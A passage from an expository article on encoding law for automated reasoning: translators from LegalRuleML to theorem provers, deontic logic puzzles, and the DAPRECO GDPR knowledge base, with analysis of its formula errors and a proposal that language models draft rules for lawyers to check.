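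Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)*, instead translate LegalRuleML rules for theorem provers, programs that try to prove a conclusion from a set of assumptions. TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Proving) is a family of standard formats for these programs. Their tool first turns the rules into an intermediate form that is not tied to any logic. The user adds one line to choose standard deontic logic or one of two dyadic deontic logics, which build the condition of a duty into the operator ("given that A, B is obligatory"). A second tool then translates everything into classical higher-order logic, which many existing provers can process.

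Each translator covers a different part of LegalRuleML:

| Translator | Variables | Suborder lists | Strengths and overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Hashmi | No | Target logic has them | Target logic has them |
| Steen and Fuenmayor | Yes | No | No |
| Governatori, Palmirani and Asif | Yes | Yes | No conversion shown |

The choice of reasoner also affects speed. An earlier comparison used artificial cases to test several reasoners on a small product-evaluation contract. The contract had eight norms, including exceptions and a duty to remove results published without approval. No reasoner could read LegalRuleML directly, so the researchers wrote the rules separately for each one. The ASP-based reasoners were generally the fastest. With 50 cases, one of them took less than 0.06 seconds, while a reasoner that builds a graph of arguments took more than half an hour. The only two reasoners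 that could explain their conclusions were among the slowest.

*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) draws two further lessons from the comparison. Few of the reasoners could process RDF data directly, and converting large datasets for the others would take too long. Comparing reasoners also requires a shared account of what norms are. Every reasoner used the same reading of the contract, so the comparison measured speed and ease of use but could not show how much independent translations of one file would disagree.

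### One file, different answers

OASIS created LegalRuleML so that programs could exchange legal rules. If each translator picks its own logic and its own part of the language, two programs can read the same file and reach different conclusions. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif write that rule languages with different semantics leave no common understanding of how to compute the consequences of rules. They present LegalRuleML as an answer, but it has the same problem because it does not fix its own semantics.

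If a translation of the credit licence example leaves out the override, a defeasible reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Ana may use her licence. Steen and Fuenmayor's translation into standard deontic logic also leaves it out, but in that logic the prohibition and the permission contradict each other, so every other statement follows.

Two translators that keep everything can still disagree, because logics differ in how they treat a violated duty. Steen and Fuenmayor use a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

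1. A person ought to help their neighbours.
2. If the person helps, they ought to tell the neighbours that they are coming.
3. If the person does not help, they ought not to tell the neighbours that they are coming.
4. The person does not help.

In DDL, the first duty holds and the person has violated it. The program discards the second rule, because the person isn't helping, and applies the third. The person therefore ought not to tell the neighbours.

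In standard deontic logic, the result depends on how the translator writes the second sentence. If the translator makes the whole conditional obligatory ("it ought to be that, if the person helps, they tell"), the first two sentences imply a duty to tell, and the last two imply a duty not to tell. Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting duties, so this is a contradiction.

Steen and Fuenmayor's translator avoids this by putting the condition outside the duty. Yet they report that their prover, Leo-III, still derived a contradiction from the four statements. This is probably because it treated "the person does not help" as true in every possible world, including the ideal ones. If so, any violated duty, including Ben's, would produce a contradiction, and a program would be useless for cases in which people break the law.

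Both dyadic logics avoid the contradiction. But in one of them, Lennart Åqvist's system E, the first two sentences imply a general duty to tell the neighbours, while the duty not to tell remains conditional on the person not helping. A user who asks simply whether the person ought to tell would get "yes" from system E and "no" from DDL.

Supporters of neutrality can reply that no deontic logic has solved all the known puzzles, so a standard that chose one would build in its faults. A neutral file can also serve several reasoners. With Steen and Fuenmayor's approach, users can change the logic by editing one line, without touching the encoded norms, so they can easily check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of logic.

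This is a good argument for neutrality in research, but it does not help two agencies that need the same answer about the same person. LegalRuleML lets them share a file of rules but cannot guarantee that they will draw the same conclusions from it, so they would also have to agree on a logic and a translator. The standard partly addresses this by letting a file link each deontic operator to an outside definition of its meaning. Steen and Fuenmayor suggest that a translator could use these links to select the logic automatically, but theirs does not do so yet. The OASIS committee could go further and publish profiles that each fix one logic and one subset of the language, with test files and the conclusions that a conforming reasoner must draw from them.

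## Encoding a whole regulation, by hand and with language models

The DAPRECO knowledge base is a set of 966 formulas that represent the GDPR in LegalRuleML. Livio Robaldo, who also sat on the LegalRuleML committee, wrote them at the University of Luxembourg in about four months. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) described it as the largest collection of LegalRuleML rules available online.

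### How Robaldo built it

Researchers, mainly at Bologna, had already prepared the other two layers by marking up the GDPR in Akoma Ntoso and building PrOnto (Privacy Ontology), a legal ontology for data protection. PrOnto defines concepts such as the data subject (the person the data are about), the controller (who decides why and how to process the data) and the processor (who processes them on the controller's behalf). It also gives each act of processing a true-or-false attribute for lawfulness, but the conditions that make processing lawful are in the formulas, not in PrOnto.

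Robaldo used an editing tool written for the project. The encoder loads the Akoma Ntoso file, selects a passage and builds a formula by picking predicates one at a time and filling in their arguments. The encoder also marks the formula as an obligation, a permission or a constitutive rule. The tool then saves the formula as LegalRuleML and automatically links it to the passage and the ontology, which avoids the kind of mistyped key found in Palmirani's study.

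The result has 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues left out Articles 51 to 76 of the GDPR, which cover supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board, because they wanted to check the compliance of controllers and processors (*Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*).

### A simple rule in reified Input/Output logic

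The formulas use reified Input/Output logic. An Input/Output rule is a pair: given the first part, the program outputs the second. Each rule belongs to one of three sets, C for constitutive rules, O for obligations and P for permissions. Two of the authors' examples fit together like this:

```
C:  x wears a tie                        -> x is elegant
O:  x is a manager, x attends the party  -> x is elegant
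```

Suppose Maria, a manager, attends the party in a tie. The program applies C first and concludes that she is elegant. It then applies O to the original facts and this new one, and outputs a duty to be elegant, which Maria has met. If the facts stated that she was not elegant, they would contradict the duty, and the program would report a violation. The two conclusions look identical, and whether each is a fact or a duty depends only on which set its rule belongs to.

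"Reified" means that the logic treats events and states as things with names of their own. In this form, the rule about managers becomes:

```
if:    a is the event of x attending the party
       a exists at time t
       x is a manager
then:  e is the state of x being elegant
       e exists at time t
```

A formula can then mention a state without asserting that it exists. For example, "John wishes to be blond" asserts that the wish exists but not that John is blond.

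One duty can depend on another. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that has made personal data public and is obliged to erase them must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request. Robaldo and his co-authors therefore pair each obligation or permission with a constitutive rule, which records as a fact that somebody is obliged or permitted to do something. If each of the 347 obligations and permissions has such a rule, these make up more than half of the 619 constitutive rules.

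Reification also keeps the formulas flat. Each side of a rule is a list of predicates joined by "and", with hardly any nesting, so an encoder can fill it in line by line. Robaldo and colleagues credit this flat structure for the speed of the encoding. But the lists are long. For example, the rule that consent makes processing lawful has 13 predicates in its condition.

### Children's consent

Under Article 6(1)(a), processing is lawful if the data subject has consented to it for a specific purpose. Article 8(1) adds a condition for online services offered directly to children. A child who is at least 16 can consent alone, but for a younger child the holder of parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent. Member states may lower the age limit, but not below 13.

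With most of the predicates left out, and with the paper's own numbering, the rules are:

```
21 (O): Processing(p)                              -> Lawful(p)
23 (C): Consent(w, p), naf exceptionArt8(p)        -> Lawful(p)
24 (C): age(w) < minAge(p)                         -> exceptionArt8(p)
25 (C): naf exceptionMinAge(p)                     -> minAge(p) = 16
26 (C): memberState(controller) = France           -> minAge(p) = 14
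```

The operator `naf` stands for negation as failure, and `naf X` holds whenever the program cannot derive X. Rule 26 is a hypothetical example of how an encoder would add a national law that lowers the limit to 14.

Suppose a 15-year-old consents to data processing in a country that has kept the default minimum age. The program cannot derive an exception to the minimum age, so rule 25 sets it at 16. The child is younger, so rule 24 derives the Article 8 exception. This blocks rule 23, so the child's consent does not make the processing lawful. Another rule, which the paper omits for space, makes it lawful if the parent consents.

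If the controller is French, rule 26 sets the minimum age at 14, so the child's consent should count. But rule 26 doesn't derive `exceptionMinAge`, so rule 25 still applies and also sets the minimum age at 16. A program that accepts both values will find that 15 is less than 16, derive the exception and reject the consent. A stricter program will report a contradiction, because a function cannot have two values. In the longer paper by Robaldo and colleagues, the French rule also derives an exception to the default age, which prevents the default of 16 from applying.

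The printed rules depart from the GDPR in other ways too:

- Rule 24 doesn't mention online services, so it would also reject a 15-year-old's consent on a paper form at a sports club.
- No rule enforces the minimum of 13, so an encoder could enter a national limit of 10.
- If the program doesn't know the child's age, it cannot derive the exception, and the consent counts. A website that never asked for ages would therefore pass.
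- In full, rules 21, 23 and 24 all require the controller to have nominated a processor. Many companies handle their customers' data themselves and have no processor. As printed, the duty to process data lawfully would not apply to them, unless whoever entered the facts recorded that the company had nominated itself.

Some of these are probably simplifications for print. But an encoder who copied the rules would copy the gaps as well.

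### Rival readings of "data breach"

Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay. ISO/IEC 27018:2014, an international security standard for cloud services, similarly requires providers to notify customers promptly of any unauthorised access to personally identifiable information. DAPRECO was intended to link the two, so that a company following the security standard could show that it also complied with the GDPR.

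Most of the link is easy. One constitutive rule makes personally identifiable information count as personal data, and another makes "promptly" count as "without undue delay". It is less clear that every unauthorised access is a data breach. The GDPR defines a breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised access. The authors therefore make this rule depend on an assumption, and invent three court rulings about it:

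```
general:  UnauthorisedAccess(e), assumption(e)  -> DataBreach(e)

Italian:  UnauthorisedAccess(e)                 -> assumption(e)
Spanish:  UnauthorisedAccess(e)                 -> not assumption(e)
French:   UnauthorisedAccess(e),
          naf exceptionSecurityTest(e)          -> assumption(e)
```

In the fictitious Italian ruling, every unauthorised access is a breach. The Spanish court also requires that a breach of security caused the access, although its formula omits this requirement and only rejects the assumption that unauthorised access is a breach. The French court exempts access that is part of a security test. The three readings are incompatible, so they are listed in LegalRuleML's Alternatives element.

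The French formula does not work as intended. Robaldo and colleagues state that the assumption holds by default unless a rule explicitly makes it false. In a security test, the French formula neither derives the assumption nor makes it false, so the default applies and the test counts as a data breach, as it does under the Italian reading. The encoder needs another rule that makes the assumption false for security tests.

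### Exceptions without overrides

LegalRuleML handles exceptions with rule strengths and overrides, but these formulas use negation as failure instead. Robaldo and colleagues argue that this is enough for legislation, because legislators usually know the general rule and some of its exceptions when they write the law. An encoder can therefore name those exceptions in advance. They think richer methods are necessary only when the program itself must determine which rule prevails, as in a system that weighs legal arguments.

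This approach works for Article 8, but it makes the rules harder to maintain. Adding the exception for children required rewriting the rule for Article 6 with a condition that refers to Article 8, which Article 6 doesn't mention. With an override, the encoder could have left the rule for Article 6 alone and added a separate statement that the rule for children prevails. That would have kept each rule closer to the passage it encodes, which is the purpose of isomorphism.

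Robaldo has since moved away from negation as failure, writing in *Deontic Logic Reified* that it makes rules much harder to use, especially for lawyers. It can also make the result depend on the order in which a program applies the rules. For example, a program that applied the consent rule before comparing the child's age with the limit could conclude that the processing was lawful before it found the exception. The paper's new logic instead uses superiority relations, which work like overrides. Robaldo considers these far more intuitive, because a lawyer only has to specify which norm is an exception to which.

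The knowledge base departs from the standard in other ways as well, as the published listings and descriptions of the file show:

| LegalRuleML feature | What the knowledge base does |
|---|---|
| Associations between text and rules | Uses them |
| Alternatives for rival readings | Uses them in the "data breach" example |
| Prescriptive statements with deontic operators | Writes every rule as a constitutive statement and marks duties and permissions in a Context |
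| Bearer of a duty | Leaves it out, because the formula already identifies the person |
| Overrides | Uses named exceptions with negation as failure |
| Suborder lists | Has none, because it contains no duties that compensate for a violation |

Using constitutive statements for everything has the most serious consequences. Rule 21 requires the processing of personal data to be lawful. A program that relied on LegalRuleML's own tags would treat the rule as a definition and conclude that all such processing *is* lawful. To avoid this, the program has to look up the rule's Context, which has a type such as `rioOnto:obligationRule`. That term comes from the project's own vocabulary, not from LegalRuleML, so the file works as an exchange format only for programs whose developers know this convention.

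### What happened when someone tried to use it

The most detailed outside look at the file is a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, *Facilitation of GDPR Compliance and Automation of Enforcement* (Frank, 2023). To help data protection authorities check companies automatically, Frank wrote a program to convert the formulas into SHACL, a web standard for checking data against constraints.

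The converter turns each constitutive rule into a query that adds facts, and each obligation into a query that finds cases where the condition holds but the conclusion doesn't. For instance, Article 12(7) requires electronic privacy icons to be machine-readable, so the query finds electronic icons that are not. The thesis describes the same method for permissions, where it makes little sense. Article 12(7) also permits controllers to add icons to their notices, and such a query would report every controller that chose not to.

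When Frank tried to convert the file to RDF, the stylesheet that comes with LegalRuleML failed with compilation errors. The formulas also used three vocabularies that weren't declared in the file. The web addresses for the project's own two vocabularies had stopped working by March 2023, and the one for PrOnto had apparently never existed. A program therefore couldn't look up the meaning of the predicates, or even of `rioOnto:obligationRule`. Frank had to sort the predicates by hand into those that describe something and those that calculate something.

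Frank also found a legal error. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their processing, subject to some exceptions. The formula instead tests whether the number of data subjects is at most 250, so a bakery with four employees and 1,000 customers would not be exempt. Taken literally, the formula doesn't count people at all, because it compares the variable for a data subject with the number 250.

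A lawyer would probably have noticed this quickly, but the published accounts of the project don't report a legal review. Robaldo and colleagues planned, as future work, to ask lawyers, data protection officers and security managers about the formulas through online questionnaires that hid the logic. They noted that no method existed for evaluating such detailed representations of law. DAPRECO's public repository has 25 commits and no releases.

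The authors also could not find errors by running the rules. Robaldo writes that nobody has implemented a reasoner for reified Input/Output logic, and that the formulas are not directly usable in practical applications. The knowledge base shows which kinds of rule the GDPR contains, and Robaldo now uses it as a source of examples. The new paper translates the formulas for Chapter II of the GDPR, which covers the principles of processing and includes Articles 6 and 8, into SPARQL, a query language for RDF, rather than LegalRuleML. The translated rules run directly on RDF data, and they run faster than the same rules do in a SHACL-based reasoner that Robaldo built earlier.

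### The cost of encoding and the use of language models

Robaldo wrote 966 formulas in about four months, or roughly eleven per working day. Horner, Mateis, Governatori and Ciabattoni (2025) cite four to five pages of law a day for an experienced encoder. At that rate, the GDPR's 88 pages in the EU's Official Journal would take about a month. The two figures are hard to compare because one page of law can contain a single rule or a dozen, and some of the GDPR's pages are introductory recitals. DAPRECO's four months also did not include the planned expert review.

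Robaldo regards having to write and update rules by hand as a key limitation of this approach, and proposes that language models write first drafts for people to check and correct. Robaldo opposes asking a model whether a company complies with the law. A model learns from past data, but the law changes. Its reasoning is also hard to inspect, and a legal conclusion needs an explicit link from each step to the next. If a model only drafts rules, a lawyer can read them before anyone relies on them, and a reasoner can then apply them the same way every time.

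Robaldo wants drafts in the new logic, and the 2025 study by Horner and co-authors tested models on encoding an Australian telecommunications code in DDL. Someone would still have to convert the drafts to LegalRuleML, although this is a mechanical task once the rules are correct. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so scores from that time are a poor guide to what they can do now.

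Faster drafting makes checking a larger share of the work. The faulty formula for Article 30(5) looks like any other in the file, and a model's mistakes could be just as hard to see. One way to find them is to run the rules on cases whose answers lawyers have already agreed on. A case about a 15-year-old French user would expose the fault in rule 26, one about a security test the fault in the French reading of "data breach", and one about a small bakery with many customers the fault in the formula for Article 30(5). Lawyers can write such cases without knowing formal logic, but the encoder needs a working reasoner to run them.
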